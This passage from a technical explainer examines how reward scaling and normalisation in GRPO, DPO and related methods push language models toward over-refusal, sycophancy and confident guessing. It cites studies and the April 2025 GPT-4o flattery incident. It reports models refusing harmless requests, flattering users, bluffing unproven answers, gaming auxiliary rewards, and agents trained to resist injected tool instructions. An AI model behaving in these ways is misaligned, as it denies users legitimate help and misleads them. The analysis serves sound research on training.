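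The same division magnifies noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each reward as the answer's true value f plus an error with variance τ². The variance of the rewards within a group is then about

Var(f) + τ²

and GRPO divides by its square root. If the answers really differ in quality, Var(f) is large and most of the advantage reflects those differences. If they are equally good, Var(f) is zero and the advantages consist entirely of error, but they are as large as for any other prompt. For example, four equally good answers that happen to score 5.05, 5.02, 4.98 and 4.95 get advantages of about +1.3, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.3.

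Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from real users, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions. On creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard, it raised the win rate from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the uncertainty ranges for the two Arena-Hard figures overlap slightly. It made little difference in mathematics, where a program marked each answer right or wrong without error. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of noise, because removing the division also changes the size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty.

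Random errors push in different directions on different prompts, so they mostly cause swings. A consistent bias is worse. If a reward model scores a cautious answer 0.01 too high whenever the alternatives are equally good, GRPO turns that small difference into a full-sized push towards caution on thousands of prompts.

### Four answers to one request

Normalising the total reward does not balance the rewards that go into it. Suppose a user makes a dangerous request and the policy writes four answers. One reward model scores helpfulness out of 10, and another scores safety as 0 or 1.

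| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 8 | 0 | +1.18 | −0.42 |
| Safe, useful overview | 6 | 1 | +0.78 | +1.19 |
| Vague reply | 2 | 1 | −0.78 | −0.21 |
| Flat refusal | 1 | 1 | −1.18 | −0.56 |

Ordinary GRPO adds the scores to get 8, 7, 3 and 2, subtracts the mean of 5 and divides by the standard deviation of 2.55. The dangerous instructions rank highest because one point for safety can't make up for seven points of helpfulness. Multiplying both scores by ten wouldn't change this ranking. A developer who meant the two rewards to count equally would be training the model to give out the dangerous instructions.

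The last column normalises each reward within the group before adding them. The standard deviation is 2.86 for helpfulness and 0.43 for safety, so normalising affects the ranking in the same way as multiplying safety by 6.6. The safe overview now ranks first, and the dangerous instructions have a negative advantage. But training still discourages the flat refusal more than the dangerous instructions.

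Here the developer could do better by dividing the helpfulness scores by ten, so that both rewards run from 0 to 1. The advantages would then be about −1.31 for the instructions, +1.49 for the overview, +0.09 for the vague reply and −0.26 for the refusal. Separate normalisation is more useful when the developer doesn't know how widely the scores vary in practice.

Its implicit weights also depend on the policy's current behaviour. If one answer in a group of four is unsafe, the safe answers get a safety advantage 2.3 higher than the unsafe one. If one in a group of sixteen is unsafe, the difference is 4.1. The safety reward therefore counts for more in a group as unsafe answers become rarer, but it contributes nothing if all the answers are safe.

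Separate normalisation can cause over-refusal if the safety score is graded. Suppose the user had asked a harmless question, and the four answers kept the same helpfulness scores but got 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 for safety. If GRPO sums the rewards first, the full answer has an advantage of +1.31 and the refusal −1.13. If it normalises them separately, the full answer has −0.10 and the refusal +0.28. Safety differences of one or two hundredths of a point, which may well be noise, have given the refusal the higher advantage. A safety score that can only be 0 or 1 avoids this problem when all four answers pass, because their safety scores are identical and there is no difference to magnify.

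### GDPO: normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026), a paper by NVIDIA researchers, proposes separate normalisation as a general method. It starts from a different weakness of summing rewards before normalising them. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each answer gets one point for each of two tests it passes. If one answer fails both tests, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one test or both. With separate normalisation, its advantage is twice as large if it passes both tests as it is if it passes one.

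Their method, GDPO, also normalises the combined advantages across the whole batch, which the four-answer example leaves out. This keeps training updates from growing as developers add rewards. Some runs failed to converge without it.

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%.

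They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the change that helped Li and colleagues. The model then produced the correct format 0% of the time. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division the updates probably came mostly from groups that differed in correctness. Dropping the division therefore works better with one noisy reward than with several rewards on different scales.

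In mathematics, the model received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |

With both methods, the model learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, but its accuracy fell. GDPO then recovered more of the accuracy than GRPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall and its longest answers grew longer. GDPO kept improving on both, but it only brought AIME accuracy back to roughly where it had started.

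The experiments also show that changing a reward's weight can have little effect when one goal is much easier than the other. For a larger model, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. The share of AIME answers over the length limit barely changed at 0.75 or 0.5 and clearly rose only at 0.25. They got better results by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

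Bai and colleagues found that models learn to refuse much more easily than they learn to be helpful, so refusing may resemble writing short answers in this respect. Lowering a safety weight, even by half, might then barely change over-refusal until the weight fell below some threshold. A similar condition for harmless prompts would reward caution only in answers that were also useful. Liu and colleagues did not test refusals, and their rewards came from programs that check answers, which are far more reliable than a model's judgement of harm.

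*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) applied GDPO to graded scores for image captions and reported better results than with GRPO. This suggests that GDPO can work with a language model as the judge, but captioning does not involve a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

### CorrGRPO: changing only the denominator

A later method takes a different approach. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out that the standard deviation in GRPO depends on how the rewards vary together. If two rewards rise and fall together, their sum varies more and GRPO makes the advantages smaller. If they conflict, the sum varies less and the advantages grow. Hu and colleagues regard this as a useful adjustment, but rewards with large scales dominate it. They therefore replace the standard deviation with a number that depends only on the correlations. For two rewards with correlation ρ, the advantage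 is

(total reward − group mean) / √(2 + 2ρ)

plus a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

In the four-answer example, ρ is −0.76 and the denominator is about 0.70. The advantages become +4.30, +2.87, −2.87 and −4.30, in the same order as the first column of advantages in the table. The dangerous instructions still have the highest advantage, and it is more than three times as large as before. CorrGRPO changes how strongly each prompt affects the model, but it can't correct a reward that ranks the answers wrongly. It also makes the advantages depend on the overall scale of the rewards again, so doubling every reward doubles the advantages.

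Rewards that directly conflict need particular care. If a group contains two identical dangerous answers and two identical refusals, helpfulness and safety have a correlation of exactly −1, so the denominator is zero apart from the small constant. The advantages are then enormous unless the two totals happen to be equal or something else limits them.

CorrGRPO nevertheless did better than GRPO in the experiments. On four coding tests, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 47.3% to 51.5%, compared with 48.9% for GDPO. Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. An agent got one point for completing the task and one for resisting the attack. This resembles over-refusal, because an agent can resist the attack by doing nothing useful.

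Qwen2.5-7B became much less useful after training with GRPO. On Agent Security Bench, which was not part of its training, it completed 64.8% of the attack-free tasks before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 59.8% after CorrGRPO. On a combined measure of usefulness and security, CorrGRPO scored 47.9% and GRPO 31.4%. CorrGRPO's lead on this benchmark was much smaller for the other two models, at 3.3 and 1.3 points. With the largest model, CorrGRPO did slightly worse than GRPO on the test tasks from the training environment.

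The agent experiment used two rewards that were each either 0 or 1, so it provides little evidence about rewards on very different scales. Hu and colleagues also did not measure whether a chatbot refuses harmless questions.

### When one reward runs out

Rewards can also become unbalanced because the model has learned all it can from one of them. Suppose an answer to a harmless question gets 1 point if it is correct, plus a bonus of 0.01 if it includes a warning. Early in training, correctness varies and the bonus hardly matters. Once all four answers to a prompt are correct, only the bonus separates them. If one answer includes the warning, its advantage is +1.73, and the other three each get −0.58. Raising the bonus to 0.1 would give the same advantages.

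*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) showed how badly this can go in AI agents. The main experiments used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent got 10 points for completing a task, plus a small reward at each step for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. The prediction rewards could add at most 0.1 to a task's total, so they looked harmless.

When every attempt at a task failed, however, the 10-point reward gave them all the same score. GRPO then magnified the remaining differences, many of them in the prediction reward. In ALFWorld and an online-shopping simulation, performance collapsed in all eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and GRPO's usual division. The ALFWorld agents became almost perfect at predicting what would happen but almost never completed a task.

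Wang varied the weight on the prediction reward to see whether a smaller one would help.

| Weight on prediction | Typical size of the largest advantages | Tasks completed after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.3 | 1% |
| 0.03 | 9.1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 1% |

The advantages were so large because GRPO compared up to 200 individual steps at once. An advantage stays below 2 in a group of four scores but can reach about 14 in a group of 200.

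Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the agents back to the level of those trained without the prediction reward. Skipping groups in which every attempt failed helped only partly. GDPO should also reduce the problem, because it applies the developer's weights after normalising each reward. A reward with a weight of 0.01 would keep its small influence even when the main reward was tied.

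The single-author study covers agents with long tasks, so its collapse rate doesn't carry over to chatbots. The cancellation is simple algebra and applies wherever GRPO sums rewards before normalizing them. A developer could watch for it by tracking how often all the answers to a prompt get the same main reward.

### Competing rewards and over-refusal

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* describes a related failure in a chatbot and links it to over-refusal. For harmful prompts, the researchers at first used two rewards, one for exploring risky readings in the reasoning and one for a safe final answer. They summed the two and applied the total to every token. For harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness.

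The safety reward soon levelled off because the answers were about as safe as it could measure. The exploration reward was harder to maximise, so it kept driving the updates long afterwards. The model's reasoning on harmless prompts changed too, and its answers to them became less helpful. The researchers attribute this to a shared KL budget, in which changes on both kinds of prompt count towards the same limit on moving away from the reference model. But the KL coefficient was only 0.001, which makes the limit very loose. Habits learned on harmful prompts may instead have spread to harmless ones through the network's shared parameters.

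GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably added to the imbalance. When all eight answers to a harmful prompt were equally safe, differences in the exploration reward alone determined the advantages, and the division scaled them up to the usual size. When the researchers left out responses whose answers were already fully safe, the exploration reward fell instead of rising. Safe reasoning and safe answers tend to occur together, and the updates now favoured both.

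Giving the reasoning and the answer separate rewards worked. The advantage for reasoning tokens depended only on the exploration reward, and the advantage for answer tokens only on the safety reward. Each advantage was calculated with its own mean and standard deviation. Exploration then increased without growing out of control, and the answers stayed safe.

The researchers summarised each model's safety under attack and its willingness to answer harmless prompts in a single score between 0 and 1.

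| Reward for harmful prompts | Trade-off score |
|---|---|
| Safety of the final answer only | 0.892 |
| Exploration and safety, summed over the whole response | 0.910 |
| Exploration and safety, each applied to its own part | 0.930 |

Separating the rewards accounts for about half of the improvement over rewarding only the final answer. Summing them also beat that baseline, despite problems during training. The score is a quadratic mean, so an unbalanced model can still score fairly high. A model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would get 0.71. A gain of 0.038 could therefore come from different combinations of safer answers and fewer refusals.

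Behaviour also varied between checkpoints and runs, as it often does when rewards compete. To reduce this variation, the researchers trained the model four times and averaged the four sets of weights. They did the same for the two baselines, which makes the comparison fair. But the scores describe the averaged models, so a developer who trained the model once could get a noticeably better or worse result.

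### Collapse into a stock answer

Training can also narrow the range of answers even when rewards don't conflict. On a test of variety, Li and colleagues' Llama model gave 5.3 meaningfully different answers per prompt before reinforcement learning and 2.1 after ordinary GRPO. If the answer that remains is a stock refusal, the model refuses too often.

GRPO can cancel an obvious remedy, a bonus for answers that differ from the others in their group. Suppose the policy writes two answers to each prompt and both get the bonus if they differ. Subtracting the group's average removes the bonus from both, so it has no effect on training. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, proved that a bonus based on comparing pairs of answers keeps only a third of its intended strength with four answers per prompt and three sevenths with eight.

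Researchers tested this with survey questions, rewarding a model with 9 billion parameters for matching the spread of opinion among people. With two answers sampled per question, GRPO made the model choose the majority opinion almost every time, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. An alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the whole group's average reward, and it reduced the error to 0.08. A simple diversity bonus can also work if it is large enough and there are four or more answers per question, but with two answers no size is enough. The experiments did not include refusals. A bonus for variety on dangerous prompts would need care, because when the other answers are refusals, the most different answer is one that complies.

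### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids advantages altogether. It trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, using the formula for the best policy in reverse. If that policy multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β), then an answer's reward must equal β log(π/π_ref), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

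−log σ( β log( π(W)/π_ref(W) ) − β log( π(L)/π_ref(L) ) )

where W is the preferred answer, L the rejected one and σ the logistic function. Training lowers the loss by increasing the probability of W relative to L. Nothing in the formula requires W itself to become more likely.

Suppose a developer wants the model to refuse dangerous requests politely, so they train it to prefer a polite refusal to a curt one. The probabilities of its responses might change as follows.

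| Reply to a dangerous request | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (preferred) | 10% | 5% |
| Curt refusal (rejected) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Compliance (not in the pair) | 80% | 94.9% |

The polite and curt refusals were equally likely before training. The polite one is now 50 times as likely as the curt one, which lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.52 at a β of 0.1. But the model now refuses about a quarter as often as before.

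*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that training a model to prefer some responses to others can move probability from the preferred responses to ones with the opposite meaning, an effect it calls likelihood displacement. Models trained this way to refuse unsafe prompts could end up refusing them less. This happened because the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs were too similar. When two refusals share most of their features inside the network, training against one tends to make both less likely.

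The reward scale, β, affects how far DPO moves the model. If 99% of raters prefer one refusal to another, the model has to multiply the odds of the preferred refusal over the other by 99 when β is 1, but by 99 to the tenth power when β is 0.1. With a small β, the probability of the rejected refusal can therefore fall much further, and the probability of the preferred one can fall with it.

PPO and GRPO are partly protected against this because they sample the chatbot's current answers. If compliance became more common, it would appear in the next batch, and a working safety reward would discourage it. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so compliance can spread without ever being scored. The paper's remedy is to measure how similar the network's internal representations of the two responses are and leave out the most similar pairs, which prevented the loss of refusals in its experiments.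 Pairing a refusal with a compliant reply instead of another refusal should also make the intended difference clearer.

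## When the reward favours flattery and guessing

Most examples of over-output so far have been dangerous answers, which a safety reward can discourage. Flattery and confident guesses don't break safety rules, so the rewards for helpfulness and accuracy have to score them below the honest alternatives, but sometimes these rewards score them higher.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the chatbot became noticeably more flattering. It also encouraged impulsive decisions and fed users' anger and doubts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. One user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

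OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. (Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear.) OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, which measure things like whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update changed how the model used user feedback, memory and newer data, partly by adding a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

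OpenAI called this an early assessment. It published no reward weights and no ablation (training runs that each leave out one change), so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs reward contributed. It also didn't say what its primary signal measures. OpenAI had seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own. The refusal formula, with praise in place of refusal, can show how such changes might still go wrong together. Suppose frank criticism of the plan to mortgage the house gets 1 point more reward than praise, and each of three changes then shifts the balance towards praise by the equivalent of 0.4 points. If β is 0.1 and the reference model praises the plan half the time, the optimum is as follows.

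| Changes included | Criticism's lead over praise | Answers that praise the plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | under 0.01% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 12% |
| All three | −0.2 | 88% |

Testing each change separately would reveal almost no problems. In a real model, the shift would be less abrupt because the gap between praise and criticism varies by prompt.

Thumbs data also differ from the comparisons reward models usually learn from. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt and has no stake in either, while a user who clicks a thumb is judging one answer, often about their own life, moments after reading it. A user who has just learned that their investment plan is reckless may click thumbs-down, and the data won't include any loss the advice prevented. The feedback is still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, such as code that doesn't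 run. But OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a new model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal this failure. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up clicks. Flattery that users liked in the training data would also win approval in the test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the good results with users. It later called that decision wrong.

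By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night, which it says reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. The original system prompt may have contributed to the problem, as OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, cited by Georgetown Law, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

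OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised sycophancy tests, more weight on hands-on testing, an optional trial phase for volunteers and clearer announcements of updates. These promises cover testing and communication, but not whether OpenAI would keep using thumbs data as a reward or how it would limit their influence. In an earlier, shorter statement, OpenAI had promised to refine "core training techniques" but gave no details.

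Three months later, Georgetown Law objected in a brief that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also blamed cuts to OpenAI's safety staff and testing time, but offered no evidence that either caused this failure. Its claim that OpenAI put heavier weights on user satisfaction goes further than OpenAI's account. OpenAI said that it added a signal and that the primary signal lost influence, which can happen without anyone deciding that user satisfaction should outweigh honest advice.

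### When a guess beats "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model's false answers begin in its initial training on text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages that. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

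Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks, which developers try to do well on, but it also applies to a training reward with the same scores.

The remedy is to charge for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs c, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

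p − (1 − p)c

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", when p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering pay only above a confidence of t, the cost has to be

c = t/(1 − t)

The cost is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper's text gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

A high penalty for wrong answers makes a model withhold answers that are probably right. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of answering correctly on each of 40 questions, an 80% chance on each of another 30, and a 40% chance on each of the remaining 30.

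| Cost of a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 74 | 26 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 62 | 8 | 30 |
| 9 | 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 |
| 99 | 99% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 9 prevents six wrong answers but also prevents 24 right ones. That may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions, so that the same model can adjust its caution to the task. Their scoring still treats every mistake alike, whether it is a date that is one day out or a fatal dose.

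Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the threshold where it was. Changing the score for "I don't know" relative to the others moves it. In general, answering pays when

p > (score for "I don't know" − score for a wrong answer) / (score for a right answer − score for a wrong answer)

GRPO can undo a carefully chosen penalty for wrong answers. Suppose the penalty is 9 and the policy writes two responses, one answer and one "I don't know". If the answer is right, the rewards are 1 and 0, which normalisation turns into advantages of +1 and −1. If it is wrong, the rewards are −9 and 0, and the advantages are −1 and +1. A wrong answer then discourages answering only as much as a right one encourages it, so training favours answering whenever the policy is more than 50% likely to be right, instead of 90%. The same happens in larger groups when only one response attempts an answer. When more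 responses do, the size of the penalty has some effect again. Subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the 90% threshold.

### Training on solvable problems only

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested what happens when training never rewards "I don't know". They used PPO to train four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A right answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but every training problem had a solution, so this reply always earned 0.

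After training, the models almost stopped declining problems that had no answer, such as those missing a key number. On one set of these problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% after. The other three models declined 1% or less after training.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and gave 1 point for answering "I don't know" to those. The table compares models trained with and without these problems.

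| Model | Unanswerable problems declined | Solved on MATH-500 | Solved on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

Three models learned to decline unanswerable problems. Their scores fell slightly on MATH-500 and more on the harder AMC competition problems. The AMC set has only 40 problems, and Shi and colleagues ran each one eight times. The smallest model learned to decline reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training data.

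The share of unanswerable problems works much like a penalty for guessing. Suppose a fraction q of the problems are unanswerable, the model can't tell which, and it has a chance p of solving one that is answerable. Trying to answer earns (1 − q)p on average and "I don't know" earns q, so declining pays when

p < q/(1 − q)

If 10% of the problems are unanswerable, declining earns more reward than trying only when the model would solve fewer than 11% of the answerable ones. If 30% are unanswerable, that threshold rises to 43%. If half are unanswerable, saying "I don't know" always earns at least as much as trying, even if the model could solve every answerable problem.

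Real models can partly tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones, so they don't decline everything. But when half the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Some of that loss may have come from having half as many solvable problems to learn from. Training also sometimes rewarded declining a problem that had a solution, because the unanswerable set contained mistakes. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of o3-mini's problems to be truly unanswerable.

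The new habit carried over to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of the unanswerable ones, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% without the extra training problems. Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. However, they tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual test.

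### A separate score for "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave "I don't know" its own score instead of adding unanswerable questions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and supplied search results with each question. Their simpler reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". Their three-level reward changed only the score for "I don't know", raising it to 0, and they also tried −0.5 and +0.5. The second column of the table gives the confidence threshold that the formula predicts for each reward.

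| Reward | Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right or not | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| "I don't know" scores −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| "I don't know" scores 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| "I don't know" scores +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The results follow the predicted order, even though GRPO's division by the standard deviation blurs the exact thresholds. Under the simpler reward, "I don't know" disappears because no group of sampled answers can raise its probability. If a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know", all the rewards are equal and nothing changes. If it also contains a right answer, "I don't know" gets a negative advantage.

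Wei and colleagues conclude that a score of 0 for "I don't know" is best, but their measure makes that result almost certain. They subtract the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones and give "I don't know" no credit, which is exactly what the reward with a score of 0 maximises. If "I don't know" were worth half a point to users, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

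On MuSiQue, a harder set of questions that each take several steps to answer, the model trained with a score of 0 responded "I don't know" about 69% of the time. It answered 15% of the questions correctly and 16% incorrectly, compared with 26% and 74% for the model trained on the simpler reward. Someone who can check answers might still prefer the second model because it gets more of them right.

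A model can also learn to refuse needlessly without a reward, as happened with one of the methods that Wei and colleagues compared with their own. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, changed the target answer to "I don't know" if the model was never right, and fine-tuned the model on these examples. On school maths problems, which were not in the training data, this model said "I don't know" 91% of the time, though it had solved 83% of them before training. The model trained with the three-level reward solved 85% and said "I don't know" to 3%.

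### Declining when the documents lack the answer

Some chatbots have to answer from documents that a search engine supplies, and should decline if the documents don't contain the answer. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) used PPO to train Llama 3.2 3B for this task. The training questions came from the BeerQA dataset and require evidence from several Wikipedia passages. With each question, the researchers supplied the relevant passages, irrelevant ones, or a mixture. When all the passages were irrelevant, the correct response was a fixed phrase meaning "no result".

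A correct response earned a bonus, and any other response received an equal penalty. Both grew from 3 to 7 points during training, while following the required format earned only 1. A second version of the training added a relevance reward, which the model received if its written reasoning got a higher score for relevance to the question from a separate ranking model than any single document did.

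The table shows average results over four sets of questions, three of which the model had not trained on.

| Model | Correctly declined (no evidence) | Needlessly declined (relevant documents only) | Needlessly declined (irrelevant documents added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 9.9% | 17.0% |
| PPO without relevance reward | 94.6% | 35.9% | 46.9% |
| PPO with relevance reward | 90.3% | 28.2% | 36.3% |

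Training made the model much better at declining when it should, but needless refusals more than tripled when it had only relevant documents. The relevance reward prevented some of these refusals, perhaps because a refusal contains little reasoning that could earn the reward. The reward also raised average accuracy with relevant documents to 54%, compared with 49% for PPO without it and 43% before training.

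The average combines very different results across the sets of questions. With relevant documents only, the rate of needless refusals on BeerQA itself rose only from 7% to 11% under PPO without the relevance reward. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions often depend on steps that the documents don't spell out, it rose from 9% to 64%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents, the StrategyQA rate reached 92%. A developer who tested only on questions like those in training would have missed most of the problem.

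The reward may explain part of this pattern. A needless refusal scored the same as a wrong answer, so the calculation for the unanswerable maths problems applies here too. If a third of the training examples lacked evidence, a model that couldn't tell which ones would do better to decline whenever its chance of answering correctly was below 50%. Before training, the model's accuracy with relevant documents was 60% on BeerQA but under 50% on the other three sets. Rajapakse and de Rijke did not vary the size of the correctness reward, so they can't say whether a smaller one would have produced fewer refusals. They consider some extra caution an acceptable trade-off in fields such as medicine.

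### When silence or bluffing takes over

The calculations so far treat a model's chance of being right as fixed, but training can raise it. A model that stops trying to answer misses that improvement. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied rewards in which one response always earns b, while an attempt earns r with probability p. A simple comparison of expected rewards suggests that the model should keep attempting answers if pr/b is greater than 1.

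In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned a guaranteed reward for saying "I don't know" to school maths problems. It was right on 70% of the problems it answered. If a right answer earns 1, saying "I don't know" is therefore the better choice at the start of training when it earns more than 0.7. Across this task and six other combinations of model and task, no model stopped attempting problems altogether in a run where the expected reward for an attempt started out higher than the guaranteed reward.

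Some runs that started slightly below 1 also recovered, because the model got better at its attempts before it abandoned them. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation on logic puzzles, where the model could earn a guaranteed reward by claiming without proof that a conclusion followed. They compared rewarding attempts that passed a check with rewarding attempts at random, at the model's success rate before training, so the average reward was the same at the start. With pr/b at 0.95, all four models trained with the checked reward recovered, while all four trained with the random one collapsed into bluffing. The outcome therefore depends on whether the reward grows as the model improves, as well as on its average size.

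In the code experiments, too large a reward for the honest answer caused a different error. Two models had to either call a program correct or call it buggy and supply an input on which it failed. Calling a program correct earned the guaranteed reward even if the program had a bug. When the reward for finding bugs was small, the models learned to call every program correct. When the researchers raised the ratio pr/b to 3, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 2, they judged correct programs about as well as before training. Like a safety weight, the reward for finding bugs works only within a certain range.

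Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a generous reward for attempts and cutting it once the model has improved. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained this way gave the honest answer at least 67% of the time. Those trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, then partly recovered to at most 47%. Nobody has shown that this schedule works for a chatbot's factual answers, where checking an attempt is much harder than checking a proof.

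### A reward with the wrong sign

The most extreme scaling error is to multiply the reward by a negative number. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on RLHF, describes a case in which a code change reversed the sign of the reward for a model meant to write text with positive sentiment.

Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, according to the paper. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and together the two reversals still kept the model close to natural language. The model therefore learned to write fluent text with the most negative sentiment it could find.

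In the refusal formula, this error replaces exp(r/β) with exp(−r/β). At a β of 0.1, a refusal that scores 0.5 higher than a dangerous answer should become 148 times as likely relative to that answer, but the reversed sign makes it 148 times less likely. The KL divergence would look normal, and the reversed reward would rise throughout the run as if training were going well, but reading a few of the model's answers would reveal the mistake.

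## How far the rewards are to blame

A reversed sign is easy to trace because a single bug explains everything the model did wrong. Needless refusals in a finished chatbot are harder to trace because they could come from the rewards, the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, the operator's system prompt, or a separate filter that blocks requests before they reach the chatbot.

### Lambert's objection

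Lambert disputes the complaint, common in 2023, that chatbots refused harmless requests because of "too much RLHF". He accepts that these models learned to tell safe requests from unsafe ones largely through RLHF. But he thinks the developers' data guidelines and training methods together set the balance between safety and other abilities, so blaming the methods alone is inaccurate. He adds that the system prompt contributed to refusals like those in the Linux and Python examples, that modern products also put filters around the chatbot, and that finished models can differ from what their developers intended.

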